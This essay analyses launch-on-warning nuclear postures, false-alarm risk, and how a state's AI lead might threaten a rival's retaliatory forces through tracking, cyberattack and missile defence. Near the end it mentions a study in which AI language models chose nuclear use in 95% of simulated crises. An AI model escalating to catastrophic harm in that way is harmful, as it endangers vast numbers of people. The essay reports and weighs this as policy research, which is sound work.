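Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run in order to prevail. If leaders know how much risk launch on warning adds, it could therefore shorten a crisis without raising the total risk. Suppose a leader will accept a total risk of 2%. If each day of a crisis adds 0.1%, the leader can hold out for about 20 days. If launch on warning raises the daily risk to 0.4%, the leader should give up after five days. But if the leader still believed that the daily risk was 0.1%, and held out for 20 days, the real risk would be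 close to 8%. On this reasoning, launch on warning does most harm when leaders do not know how dangerous it is, and they would struggle to judge that danger in six minutes from an incomplete report.

If Powell is right, mutual alarm is less likely to drive a leader to choose a first strike. His argument is less reassuring about a false alarm during a crisis, since a leader who believes that missiles are already in the air can no longer end the danger by conceding. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the optimists and the pessimists may each be right about different crises, depending partly on how much the states would gain by using nuclear weapons first. A crisis between two states with well-hidden submarines fits Powell's account better than one in which either side fears losing its whole force.

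### A third state's sensors

Schelling and Powell mostly wrote about two rivals, but three large powers now have warning satellites and radars. The shortest path for a missile from the American silo fields to China or North Korea crosses Russia or passes close to it. So does the shortest path from China's new silo fields to the United States. In a war between China and the United States, Russian satellites and radars could therefore both correctly show many missiles coming towards Russia.

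A second kind of sensor would not correct this mistake. Russian officers would have to rely on the predicted points of impact, which can change if the warheads manoeuvre, and on whatever Washington or Beijing told them. They might also suspect that a few of the missiles were meant for Russia. A war between two states can therefore also cause false alarms in a third. If the first launch had itself been a mistake, one faulty warning could draw all three powers into war.

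A third power also makes it harder for two rivals to relax their readiness to launch. Schelling compared such rivals to two armed watchmen in the same building, each of whom might meet a burglar or the other watchman in the dark. Both would be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, but the possibility of a burglar limits how long either can wait. China and the United States might agree to wait longer before firing at each other, but the United States would still have to consider Russia. Schelling also mentioned Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a third party might deliberately start a war between two others with an attack of unclear origin.

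### Deciding during the attack

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of launch on warning without the rush. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, suggested letting a president who receives a warning order a strike that takes place later. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) develop his idea in *Prove It Before You Use It* and call it "decide under attack". The president cancels the order if the warning is false, but if a real attack kills the president, the forces still carry it out.

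The president can arrange retaliation without firing anything, which is a good answer to decapitation. It does not save the silo missiles, which would still be in the ground when the warheads arrived. Falcone and colleagues accept this limitation, relying on Montoya and Kemp's finding that many would survive.

They also admit that an enemy could feed false signals into several warning systems at once, wait for the president to give the delayed order, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that other ways of communicating would still work, since no bombs would have fallen. That is probably right, but the scheme still has the fault that Wohlstetter saw in bombers that fly on to their targets unless recalled, because the attack goes ahead if no message arrives.

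A president may also give a delayed order too freely because it seems safe. Suppose a president gives the order in a tenth of serious false alarms, and one cancellation in a hundred fails. With one such alarm every 20 years, the yearly risk is one in 20,000, a tenth of the risk in the first example of launch on warning. If the president gives the order every time, the risk rises to one in 2,000, the same as in that example. The remedy is to make the crews wait for evidence of nuclear explosions as well as for the deadline, which would make the scheme similar to the Soviet Perimeter system.

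### De-alerting and the race to re-alert

An agreement between rivals to wait longer before launching would be hard to check. As Schelling saw, how a warning system works in practice depends on how long a leader will wait to be sure, and nobody can inspect that in advance. De-alerting means making physical changes to weapons so that nobody can fire them quickly. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) proposes changes that would take 24 to 72 hours to reverse. Maintenance crews could switch off the launch circuits inside the silos, and would have to go back in to switch them on again. They could also remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. Submarines at sea would no longer stay ready to fire within 15 minutes.

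Part of the benefit would come from preventing Russian mistakes. Blair and colleagues say that a Russian president has two to four minutes to decide whether to launch after radars detect incoming missiles. If most American missiles needed a day's work before launch, a sudden warning that hundreds were on their way would be much harder to believe. They recommend that the United States take the first steps without waiting for Russia, and that the two countries then agree to limit each side to 200 to 250 alert warheads, with no more than 100 on land-based missiles.

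The Pentagon's main objection is that both sides would race to put de-alerted forces back on alert in a crisis. Each would see the other's crews returning to the silos and fear that whoever finished first would strike. This is the same spiral Schelling described, but set off by maintenance crews rather than warning systems. Blair and colleagues reply that winning the race would be worthless if the loser could still retaliate a day or two later from submarines that nobody could find.

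Their reply is convincing for the United States, as long as its submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. It does not help a state without a comparable force at sea. If most of that state's missiles were in silos and its rival could ready missiles first, de-alerting would expose it to the attack it feared. Lowther and Williams's argument about two waves also applies here, because a missile that needs a day to prepare will still be in its silo when the second wave arrives. De-alerting is therefore safest for the states that least need launch on warning.

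### Removing the silo missiles

Blair and colleagues would eventually abolish the American silo missiles. They propose five new submarines, three of them normally at sea with 384 warheads, and a reserve of 40 bombers in case the submarines have problems. These forces would target leadership sites and industry, which would still be there the next day, instead of enemy nuclear forces. The United States would then have no silo missiles to save by firing early and no targets it had to hit within half an hour.

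The objection to giving up silos is that an enemy would need hundreds of nuclear warheads to destroy 400 of them and could not hide such an attack. Without them, three submarines at sea and a few bases would hold almost the whole American force. Lowther and Williams point out that conventional torpedoes could sink the submarines. If the enemy also struck the bases with cruise missiles, it might disarm the United States without using a nuclear weapon. Keeping more submarines at sea would answer much of this objection, though at a cost that Blair and colleagues hoped to avoid. Lowther and Williams would rather build mobile land-based missiles, so both camps agree that a force able to ride out an attack would be better than one that must launch on warning.

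### Announcing launches

Launch notification means telling other countries about missile tests and space launches in advance. If the notice reaches the radar crews, it could prevent alarms like the one a Norwegian rocket caused in 1995, but not alarms that occur when no rocket has been launched.

A state might announce a missile test to hide an attack, but the announcement would cover only a few missiles, too few to disable a large nuclear force. A strike on the leadership is more worrying, because one missile aimed at the capital could be enough. Advance notice of missile tests therefore reassures a state most when its command system could survive the loss of its capital.

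Schelling suggested that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system, because each side suffers from the other's false alarms. But an improvement that made it easier to detect more real attacks could also lead a state to accept more false alarms.

### Early launch only in a crisis

A state could also allow early launch only once a crisis had begun, as China may intend to do. This would keep a false alarm from a faulty chip from triggering a launch in peacetime. It would give up little deterrence if McDonnell is right that an attack without warning is very unlikely.

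How much a state would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by allowing early launch only in crises depends on how much of that risk arises in calm periods. If crises like the one in the earlier example happened once in 50 years, they would add an average of about one in 6,000 to the yearly risk. Calm periods would add about one in 2,000, so the state would avoid about three-quarters of the total. But if leaders in calm times were ten times less likely to act on a false alarm, it would avoid only about a quarter.

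The objection to using launch on warning only in a crisis is that this is when leaders are most ready to believe a warning. Someone would also have to decide that the crisis had begun, and switching the force to launch on warning would itself look like preparation for an attack. A state could reduce this risk by making the switch early and announcing it, but leaders who are trying to calm a crisis will want to delay and may then order the switch at the most dangerous moment.

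## How an AI lead could weaken a rival's retaliation

A state's need for early launch depends on how much of its force an attacker could destroy, and attackers have become much better at destroying silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 it was about 90%, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises research by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In the earlier worked example, two such warheads for each of the 300 silos would leave three missiles instead of 12.

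This improvement came from better navigation and guidance, and it threatens only missiles whose position the attacker already knows. But *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that hiding missiles was also becoming less reliable, and AI could make much more difference there. An AI leader is a state whose AI is far enough ahead of its rivals' to give it military abilities they lack. Such a state might find a rival's mobile missiles, track its submarines, disrupt its command system, or shoot down any missiles it managed to fire.

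### Finding mobile missiles

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and probably collects more data than its analysts can study. Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, made this point in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He suggested training software on pictures of missile launchers, including the many launchers that China has paraded through Beijing. The software could then pick out likely launchers in new images and greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search.

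A mobile missile launcher also depends on other vehicles. In most countries the warheads travel separately with their own crew, and both launcher and warheads need guards, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) explains. The extra vehicles and radio messages give an attacker more to detect with satellites, drones or even hacked security cameras.

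An attacker who finds a launcher still has to hit it. If a satellite detects a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow this down. The attacker must either keep the launcher in view and redirect the weapon, or spread several nuclear warheads over the area. Doubling the launcher's speed would make that area four times as large, so Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the simple ways to protect it.

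The attacker would also have to do this for every launcher at once. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) found that simple changes in how crews operate could easily keep mobile missiles survivable. MacDonald thinks other researchers have underestimated how hard the missiles are to track because they assume crews will operate them badly. Lalwani lists countermeasures such as nets over roads, decoy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud.

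There is little direct evidence of what AI adds. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers it too early to measure AI's effect on the nuclear balance. He thinks constant drone surveillance and software that merges data from many sources might allow an attacker to track launchers in nearly real time. But he doubts that the attacker could pass on every launcher's position and strike before the launchers moved.

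In a surprise attack, this problem could largely disappear. The independent writer Govind Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. Because garrisons don't move, AI tracking would matter most in a crisis, when the launchers had dispersed and their owner was counting on them to survive.

### Tracking submarines

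A submarine makes some noise, its steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its wake may leave a slight pattern on the surface that satellite radar can detect. AI might combine these faint signals to recognise a submarine that no single sensor could identify. The US Office of Naval Research has already tried to train software to outperform people at tracking. Underwater drones and fixed sensors could add data, especially in narrow passages that submarines must use to reach the open ocean.

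Better AI would not remove the physical obstacles to finding submarines, however. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier, and submarines are becoming quieter. Small drones have little power and cannot easily report what they hear without revealing themselves. Horowitz thinks that monitoring even the narrow passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

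The attacker also needs to find every submarine. If it had an independent 90% chance of tracking each of five submarines, it would have only a 59% chance of tracking all five. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy accepts that the American navy was very good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, but says the tracking never came close to making a disarming strike possible. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, while American ones had direct access to two oceans. If it had tracked every submarine, the United States would still have had to destroy the rest of the Soviet nuclear force.

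China's submarines are now more exposed than America's. China has six, and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 review of Chinese writing. But they usually stay near home, where China can protect them. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and drones that threaten submarines can also help defend them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

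### Disrupting the command system

A cyberattack might blind a rival's warning system or stop a launch order from reaching the crews. AI could make such an attack easier by searching software for flaws and rewriting malicious code to avoid detection. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, but also the hardest to assess. He thinks such an attack might mainly serve to give the attacker more time. If a rival could not send orders for an hour, the attacker would have that hour to hunt for missiles that had survived the first strike.

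Researchers can measure how well an AI system breaks into practice networks, but a good result does not show that it could break into a nuclear command network, whose design is secret and whose equipment may be old or disconnected from other networks. To rehearse, an attacker would need a model of the target, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network. If the attacker tested on the real network instead, the rival might take the test for the start of a war.

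*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not on a network, but that the systems carrying launch orders might be vulnerable. Those systems have many backups. The American command system has more than 150 parts, some nuclear states have bunkers 700 metres underground, and airborne command posts are hard to track. Even cutting every link might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same purpose.

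### Improving missile defence

Missile defences have to distinguish real warheads from decoys. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American research group that favours missile defence, argued that satellites that track a missile throughout its flight would help with this. AI could also help by comparing data from many sensors.

AI that can tell warheads from decoys could make missile defence much more effective. Pimpale puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If 18 warheads arrived with four decoys each, and the defence could not tell them apart, it could fire at only 44 of the 90 objects. It would destroy about five warheads, and 13 would get through. If AI identified every decoy, the defence could fire at least two interceptors at each warhead, and only about three would get through.

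However, the software would have to learn from data about the enemy's decoys, which the enemy keeps secret. The enemy could also run misleading missile tests, so that software trained on them learned the wrong patterns. A larger attack would still exhaust the interceptors.

Hitting missiles soon after launch, before they release any decoys, would avoid the identification problem but require an enormous number of interceptors in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600, because the defender does not know where the missile will launch from. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough to make 100,000 affordable in the 2030s. That forecast is speculation about manufacturing as much as about AI. A rival would also see the interceptors going into orbit. The Trump administration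 estimated that building Golden Dome would take three years, which the essay considers generous.

A defence only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, so small improvements in finding and intercepting missiles could together be dangerous.

### From weak retaliation to none

In the earlier example, a state has 300 missiles in silos and 60 on road vehicles, and its enemy's defences can stop 20 warheads. Suppose AI lets the enemy find and destroy 90% of the mobile missiles instead of half, and nothing else changes.

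| | Half of the mobiles found | 90% of the mobiles found |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles left after ride-out | 12 | 12 |
| Mobile missiles left after ride-out | 30 | 6 |
| Total left after ride-out | 42 | 18 |
| Warheads that arrive after ride-out | 22 | 0 |
| Warheads that arrive after early launch | about 281 | about 257 |

A state that rides out the attack can no longer retaliate even weakly, as it could before, even if its leaders and communications survive. Launching early still delivers about as many additional warheads (257, compared with 259 before), but these now include the first few, which matter most.

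The attacker would be unwise to rely on the zero in the table, because 18 surviving missiles is only an average. If each missile's survival is independent of the others', there is roughly a one-in-four chance that more than 20 will survive and at least one warhead will arrive. To reduce that chance to one in 1,000, the defences would have to stop about 32 warheads. In practice, a trick that hid one launcher might hide many, which would make a much higher number of survivors more likely. The result also depends on how many mobile launchers the attacker finds. If it found 80% of them, four warheads would arrive on average.

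A state with the 100 hidden submarine warheads considered earlier could ride out even this attack and deliver 98 warheads. An AI lead would therefore put the most pressure on a state that had few submarines or did not trust the ones it had.

Early launch also does not protect against an attack on the command system. If F is again the fraction of silo missiles that leave in time, 288F − 2 warheads arrive. A cyberattack that held F to one half would cut the total from 257 to 142, and one that stopped every launch would reduce it to zero.

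### Whether countermeasures could keep up

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, thinks assured retaliation may be ending. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she predicted that sensors everywhere, with AI analysing their data, would make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable in 20 to 25 years. Commercial satellites could already photograph the same place several times a day and produce images through cloud and darkness. She had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but progress in quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make more sensitive instruments, had made her less sure. If mobile missiles and submarines became vulnerable, countries would face the same pressure to launch early that they now face with silo missiles.

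She acknowledged that hitting a large mobile force in real time would still be extraordinarily difficult, and that defenders could use the new technology too. She also expected the major nuclear powers to become vulnerable at about the same time, because each would keep up with the others. This shared vulnerability might even be stabilising. With an AI lead, however, one state's hidden forces could become vulnerable while its rival's remained safe.

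Goldstein and Salib cite a much stronger claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Pimpale thinks that even without superintelligence, a state with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. He estimates that the state could become able to disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. The forum essay argues that a nuclear deterrent would protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily. It also says that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry, and that Russia is more exposed.

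Winter-Levy and Lalwani object first that powerful AI would still be limited by the laws of physics. This objection is convincing for submarines and deep bunkers but less so for cyberattack, where the limits depend mainly on how well people have built and protected their software.

Skeptics also object that nobody could test the attack. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing that China had been trying to deceive it. RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make deception more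 effective and allow deterrence to survive.

They also stress that even if AI let the United States destroy 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. No technical finding can settle how much loss a leader would accept, and a rival cannot safely assume that a US leader would accept none.

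The claim that better AI would defeat every countermeasure also assumes that research is what slows a military programme down. Pimpale concedes that experiments would eventually limit the pace. After the research, the leader would still have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, while the defender might only have to hang nets over roads or build more decoys, which doesn't require equally good AI.

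To protect its forces, a rival needs to know what it is defending against. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved faster than a rival could adapt, the rival could be dangerously vulnerable for a time. This seems most likely if the breakthrough were in analysing data the leader already collected, because the rival would see nothing new being built.

### Why a rival may act before the ability exists

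A state that leads in AI would need to be almost certain of success before trying to disarm a nuclear rival. The rival would need much less evidence to start worrying. Doubts about whether an AI system had found every missile might restrain the leading state, but they would not reassure the rival's generals, whose job is to make sure some missiles survive.

Military planners usually prepare for the worst case. In the 1970s, for example, the Pentagon made worst-case forecasts for its own silos. Gottemoeller observes that the United States has prepared for a disarming strike for almost 70 years without ever knowing how real the danger was.

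A rival can use satellites to count silos and interceptors, but not to see what an AI program has learned to do. The leader could not easily prove that its AI was unable to track the rival's missiles, and showing the rival the software might reveal how to defeat it. The rival would have to judge from rumours, public demonstrations and the leader's boasts. Horowitz warns that people often overestimate a new technology at first, and he expects states to act on what they believe it can do. An AI leader that exaggerated its abilities to impress its rivals might therefore frighten them into changing their forces unnecessarily.

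Such changes also take years. China's new silo fields were still only partly loaded more than five years after work on them began. If Pimpale is right that a large AI lead could produce a disarming capability in two to five years, a rival that waited for proof of that capability might not have time to respond. His estimate may well be wrong, but the rival has to decide whether to respond before it knows.

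CGSR (2026), the summary of a workshop at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that Russia and China both appear to think they are still vulnerable to American nuclear pre-emption, despite more than a decade of modernising their forces. American policy gives them some reason to think so. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment noted that current American nuclear strategy rests partly on the premise that victory in a nuclear war is possible.

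Some Chinese analysts see the use of AI in the American command system as a danger to China's second strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In 2021 an article in the PLA's newspaper warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and attack launchers, command posts and warning sensors, giving an enemy "unilaterally assured destruction". Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argued the same year that AI could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons, especially if their country had a launch-on-warning policy.

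Other Chinese writers are sceptical. One argued in 2020 that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy hardened silos, and that they lacked the range to search for launchers in remote mountains or submarines in the open ocean. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, an earlier study by Li Bin of Tsinghua University, examined whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could track China's DF-31 mobile missiles. Li concluded that simple countermeasures might defeat the tracking, but that the United States had so many warheads that the missiles might still not survive. He thought neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

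These writings are evidence of what Chinese experts fear, but not of what Xi Jinping believes or has ordered. Several of the warnings are at least five years old, so Chinese experts worried about AI long before anyone had shown it could find a hidden nuclear force.

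## How rivals could respond to an AI lead

If an AI leader learned to limit the damage of retaliation, a rival might adopt launch on warning and then fire in response to an attack that was not happening. This would require the rival to fear disarmament and early launch to address that fear. The rival would also need the means to launch early and would have to prefer launch on warning to its other options. Finally, someone would have to believe a false alarm and fire.

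### Fear of disarmament

Russia and China already seem to doubt the safety of their forces, so the fear is plausible. Talk of an AI race probably makes it worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments see AI as a winner-take-all contest. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but no government would feel safe with 16% of its rival's AI capability. The commentary also cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead.

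A government that fears falling behind in AI may be worried about its economy or its computer networks, and launch on warning protects neither. A lead in AI is also only loosely comparable to a lead in warheads, because a state with much worse AI might still be able to hide its missiles.

Horowitz describes a fear that AI could make conventional war so fast that a government would lose before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. A government that expected this might adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation as a precaution. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear plans already assume a conventional war is going badly, and that even a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. The exception is a state that runs its conventional and nuclear forces through the same command networks, since attacks on one would damage the other.

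### Where early launch fails

An AI lead would mostly threaten a rival's mobile missiles, submarines and command system, which early launch does little to protect. Early launch would still matter more, because silo missiles might be all the rival had left.

Launch on warning also works only if sensors can detect the attack. Satellites cannot detect a torpedo that sinks a submarine or malicious code that stops an order from reaching its crew. In a conventional war, a state might lose its submarines one at a time over several weeks. No single loss would be a warning of nuclear attack, so a government that launched nuclear weapons in response would be using them first.

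The command system also has to work within minutes. In the earlier example, in which the enemy finds 90% of the mobile missiles, early launch delivers about 257 warheads. If disruption lets only 10% of the silo missiles launch in time, about 27 warheads arrive.

Even if the attacker stopped 90% of the launches, launching on warning would still deliver slightly more than the 22 warheads the state could deliver by riding out the attack when the enemy could find only half its mobile missiles. Early launch would therefore restore roughly the ability to retaliate that the AI leader had taken away, but it would add a risk of firing by mistake. An attacker able to stop 90% of the launches might also be able to stop them all.

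An AI leader could also spoof the rival's sensors so that its screens showed nothing unusual, leaving the rival no warning to act on. If the screens went blank, the rival would know that something was wrong but not whether it was under attack. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack in any ten-minute period is one in 100,000, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that an attacker would blind the sensors first nine times out of ten, and that the sensors fail without explanation in one ten-minute period in 10,000, or about five times a year. The chance that a blackout means an attack is then only about 8%.

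If foreign hackers who were merely spying caused ten times as many blackouts, the chance would fall below 1%. Frightened officers might instead conclude that it had risen, because they would know that an enemy was inside their network.

### Who could launch early in time

A state that starts from nothing needs years to build warning sensors, missiles that are ready to launch and a fast command system. If an AI lead could produce a disarming capability as quickly as Pimpale expects, a state that started building only after the lead appeared would probably finish too late. The states most likely to adopt launch on warning are therefore those that already have most of the equipment.

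Russia already has the equipment to launch on warning, but an AI lead could make a Russian president more likely to believe a warning. Suppose one serious false alarm occurs every 20 years. If the chance that it causes a launch rises from 1% to 5%, the yearly risk of accidental war rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400.

Newer weapons may make early launch harder for everyone. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches a glider, so a government would mainly lose early radar confirmation and a reliable prediction of the target. It might then have to choose between firing on satellite data alone and giving up launch on warning.

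### The alternatives

Whether a rival would prefer early launch depends on its alternatives. One way to compare the options is by what the state in the example would need to deliver the same 27 warheads after riding out the attack. It has 18 missiles left and the defences stop 20 warheads, so it would need about 29 more surviving missiles.

| Change | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| More silo missiles, if the enemy aims two warheads at each | About 720 |
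| More mobile missiles, if the enemy still finds 90% | About 290 |
| Better concealment of the 60 existing mobile missiles | The enemy finds 42% instead of 90% |
| Warheads on submarines that the enemy cannot find | 29 |

Adding silos works poorly against an enemy that can add more warheads, although this enemy would need 1,440 of them. If it had no extra warheads, about 29 extra silo missiles would be enough.

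Concealment can be inexpensive, and crews can adopt simple measures like nets and decoys within weeks. But dispersing missiles with their warheads makes accidents and theft more likely, and a rival may mistake it for preparation to attack. Concealment may also stop working if the AI leader finds a way to see through it.

A few hidden submarines would do more to preserve a rival's ability to retaliate than hundreds of new land-based missiles. However, a new fleet is expensive and takes a decade or more to build, and a cyberattack on communications could weaken even a fleet that nobody can find.

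Pre-delegation addresses that problem better than early launch. Within days, a government can authorise commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. The risk of a mistaken launch grows with the number of people who hold this authority. If each of 20 commanders has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of firing by mistake in a year, the chance that at least one will is about one in 500. A communications failure could also mislead several of them at once. Requiring evidence of nuclear explosions as well as lost contact would make such a mistake much less likely.

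Automated retaliation goes further by removing the commander from the decision. Like Perimeter, an automatic system could wait until it detected nuclear explosions, so a false report of missiles would not set it off. But it would depend entirely on its sensors and software, the parts a state behind in AI would have the most trouble protecting.

A rival that already has missiles ready to fire needs no new equipment for pre-emption. It might attack before the AI leader had planned any strike, because it expected to be helpless later. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains this as a commitment problem, a term it takes from political scientist James Fearon. Both sides might be better off if the AI leader promised never to use its advantage, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once its rivals could no longer retaliate.

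Let W be the rival's loss from a nuclear war now, L its loss if the AI leader comes to dominate it, and p the chance of that domination. Attacking now makes sense only if

pL > W.

If domination would be twice as bad as war, p has to exceed one half to justify attacking. If the two would be equally bad, even certain domination would not justify it. Since the AI leader could still devastate its rival today, W is enormous, which makes a deliberate nuclear attack a very poor choice for nearly any country. It may look better to a ruler who would lose power either way and would not suffer most of the war's harm. Sabotaging the AI leader's data centres would be less damaging than nuclear war, so a rival would probably consider that first, though sabotage could also escalate.

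The rival could also bargain or give way. The essay recommends agreements to share power over AI as well as its benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. The commitment problem makes such agreements difficult. AI might eventually help by inspecting weapons programmes without revealing their secrets, but according to the essay, the danger will probably arrive before governments trust such tools. Conceding a single dispute is easier, because a rival that backs down over an island or a blockade does not have to trust a promise about the next 50 years.

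The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a state that already has some nuclear missiles.

| Response | Speed | Cost | Risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Immediate with existing equipment, otherwise years | High if the state must build the system | High in a crisis |
| More land-based missiles | Years | High | Low if the state can wait to fire |
| Better concealment | Weeks for simple measures | Low | Low, but dispersal can cause alarm |
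| More submarines | A decade or more | Very high | Low |
| Pre-delegation | Days | Low | High |
| Automated retaliation | Probably years | Moderate | Depends on the trigger |
| Pre-emption | Immediate | Low until the war begins | High if the state misreads its enemy |
| Bargaining or concession | Days to years | Mostly political | Very low |

### Slow and fast advances

If the AI leader pulled ahead slowly, a rival could hide its missiles better while it built submarines and tougher communications. It might use launch on warning only until these were ready, as the Pentagon said in 1979 that it would. But having better options does not guarantee that a government will rely on them. The Pentagon's interim option outlasted the Cold War, and China is acquiring the means to launch early even though it has had years to build mobile missiles and submarines.

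A fast advance would leave a rival too little time for most construction. The rival could still disperse its launchers, lower its threshold for firing, give commanders launch authority in advance, strike first or make concessions. Dispersal and concession are the safer choices, but a proud or frightened government might refuse to concede, and dispersal would not help if the AI leader could already track the launchers. The risk of accidental war may therefore depend more on how quickly AI advances than on how far it eventually advances.

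*AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly argues for a lasting slowdown in AI, while expressing doubt that anyone knows how to bring one about. It is more cautious about a temporary pause, because progress might be more explosive when the pause ended, or some states might continue in secret. A pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the danger. It would also give a rival time to protect its forces, but only if the rival started work before the pause ended.

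### AI inside the warning system

A rival could also put AI into its own warning system. Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, because they have more reason to accept risks. If he is right, a state whose second strike is threatened by a rival's AI lead would be more tempted than that rival to depend on AI, even though its own AI is weaker.

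The best reason to use AI is that it could recognise a launch sooner, which would give officers longer to investigate. Barrett and colleagues' figures imply that two more minutes in a submarine attack would cut the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline from about 40% to about 22%. In an ICBM attack, the extra time would make little difference, because officers already have time to resolve nearly every alarm. Horowitz adds that leaders can think more deliberately when they are less hurried, and that software might catch mistakes made by tired or frightened people.

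But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the software largely on simulations. It might learn features of the simulations that real missiles lack. An enemy could also feed it false signals or tamper with it.

Testing would not easily reveal these faults. To be 95% confident that a system produces no more than one serious false alarm every 20 years, engineers would have to run it for about 60 years without one. They could shorten this with simulations, but those would test the system only against situations they had thought to include. They could not measure how often it missed real attacks.

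Operators may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz points to Petrov, who doubted the Soviet computer in 1983. A later officer in his position might assume that a better system had already ruled out false alarms caused by reflected sunlight, or a government might have removed the officer to save time. After a few errors, officers may instead ignore a system that has since become reliable. Horowitz wants training and experience to match officers' trust to the system's actual performance.

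If leaders trust a warning system too much, they could cancel out a large technical improvement. Suppose AI cuts serious false alarms from one every 20 years to one every 200 years. Because alarms are rare, leaders believe them, and the chance that a false alarm causes a launch rises from one in 100 to one in five. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch doubles, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000.

Armies have good reasons to avoid this. Horowitz stresses that they want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. American officers have been slow to adopt AI in critical systems, partly because they find it hard to validate. A state that feared imminent disarmament might relax those standards, especially if its engineers could show that the systems had performed well in exercises.

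### Will leaders hand over the launch decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, because politicians are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. In a democracy, proposing it could end a career, and authoritarian rulers such as Xi have even less reason to share power. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

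The commentary therefore gives little weight to a King's College London study in which AI language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those simulations put the models in a role no government plans to give them. American law also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

This argument is convincing about the launch order in peacetime but weaker for a ruler who expects to die in a first strike, because an automatic system that he switches on himself and that acts only after his death takes no power from him while he is alive. Soviet leaders still rejected such a system, though some of their officers had wanted one.

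An accidental war can start even when a human makes the launch decision. A president might have six minutes to decide while a screen shows a 99% chance of attack. If that number is wrong and nobody has time to explain where it came from, human control over the launch will not prevent the mistake. AI Frontiers partly concedes this by warning that people under time pressure settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials had days to discard some of their most dangerous proposals.

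### The odds of the whole sequence

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival without launch on warning comes to fear disarmament. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance that launch on warning would help, a 70% chance that the rival could build the system in time, and a 30% chance that it would choose to rely on it. The chance of all four is about 8%. If a serious false alarm occurs once every 20 years and each has a one-in-100 chance of causing a launch, the overall risk of accidental war over ten years is about one in 2,400.

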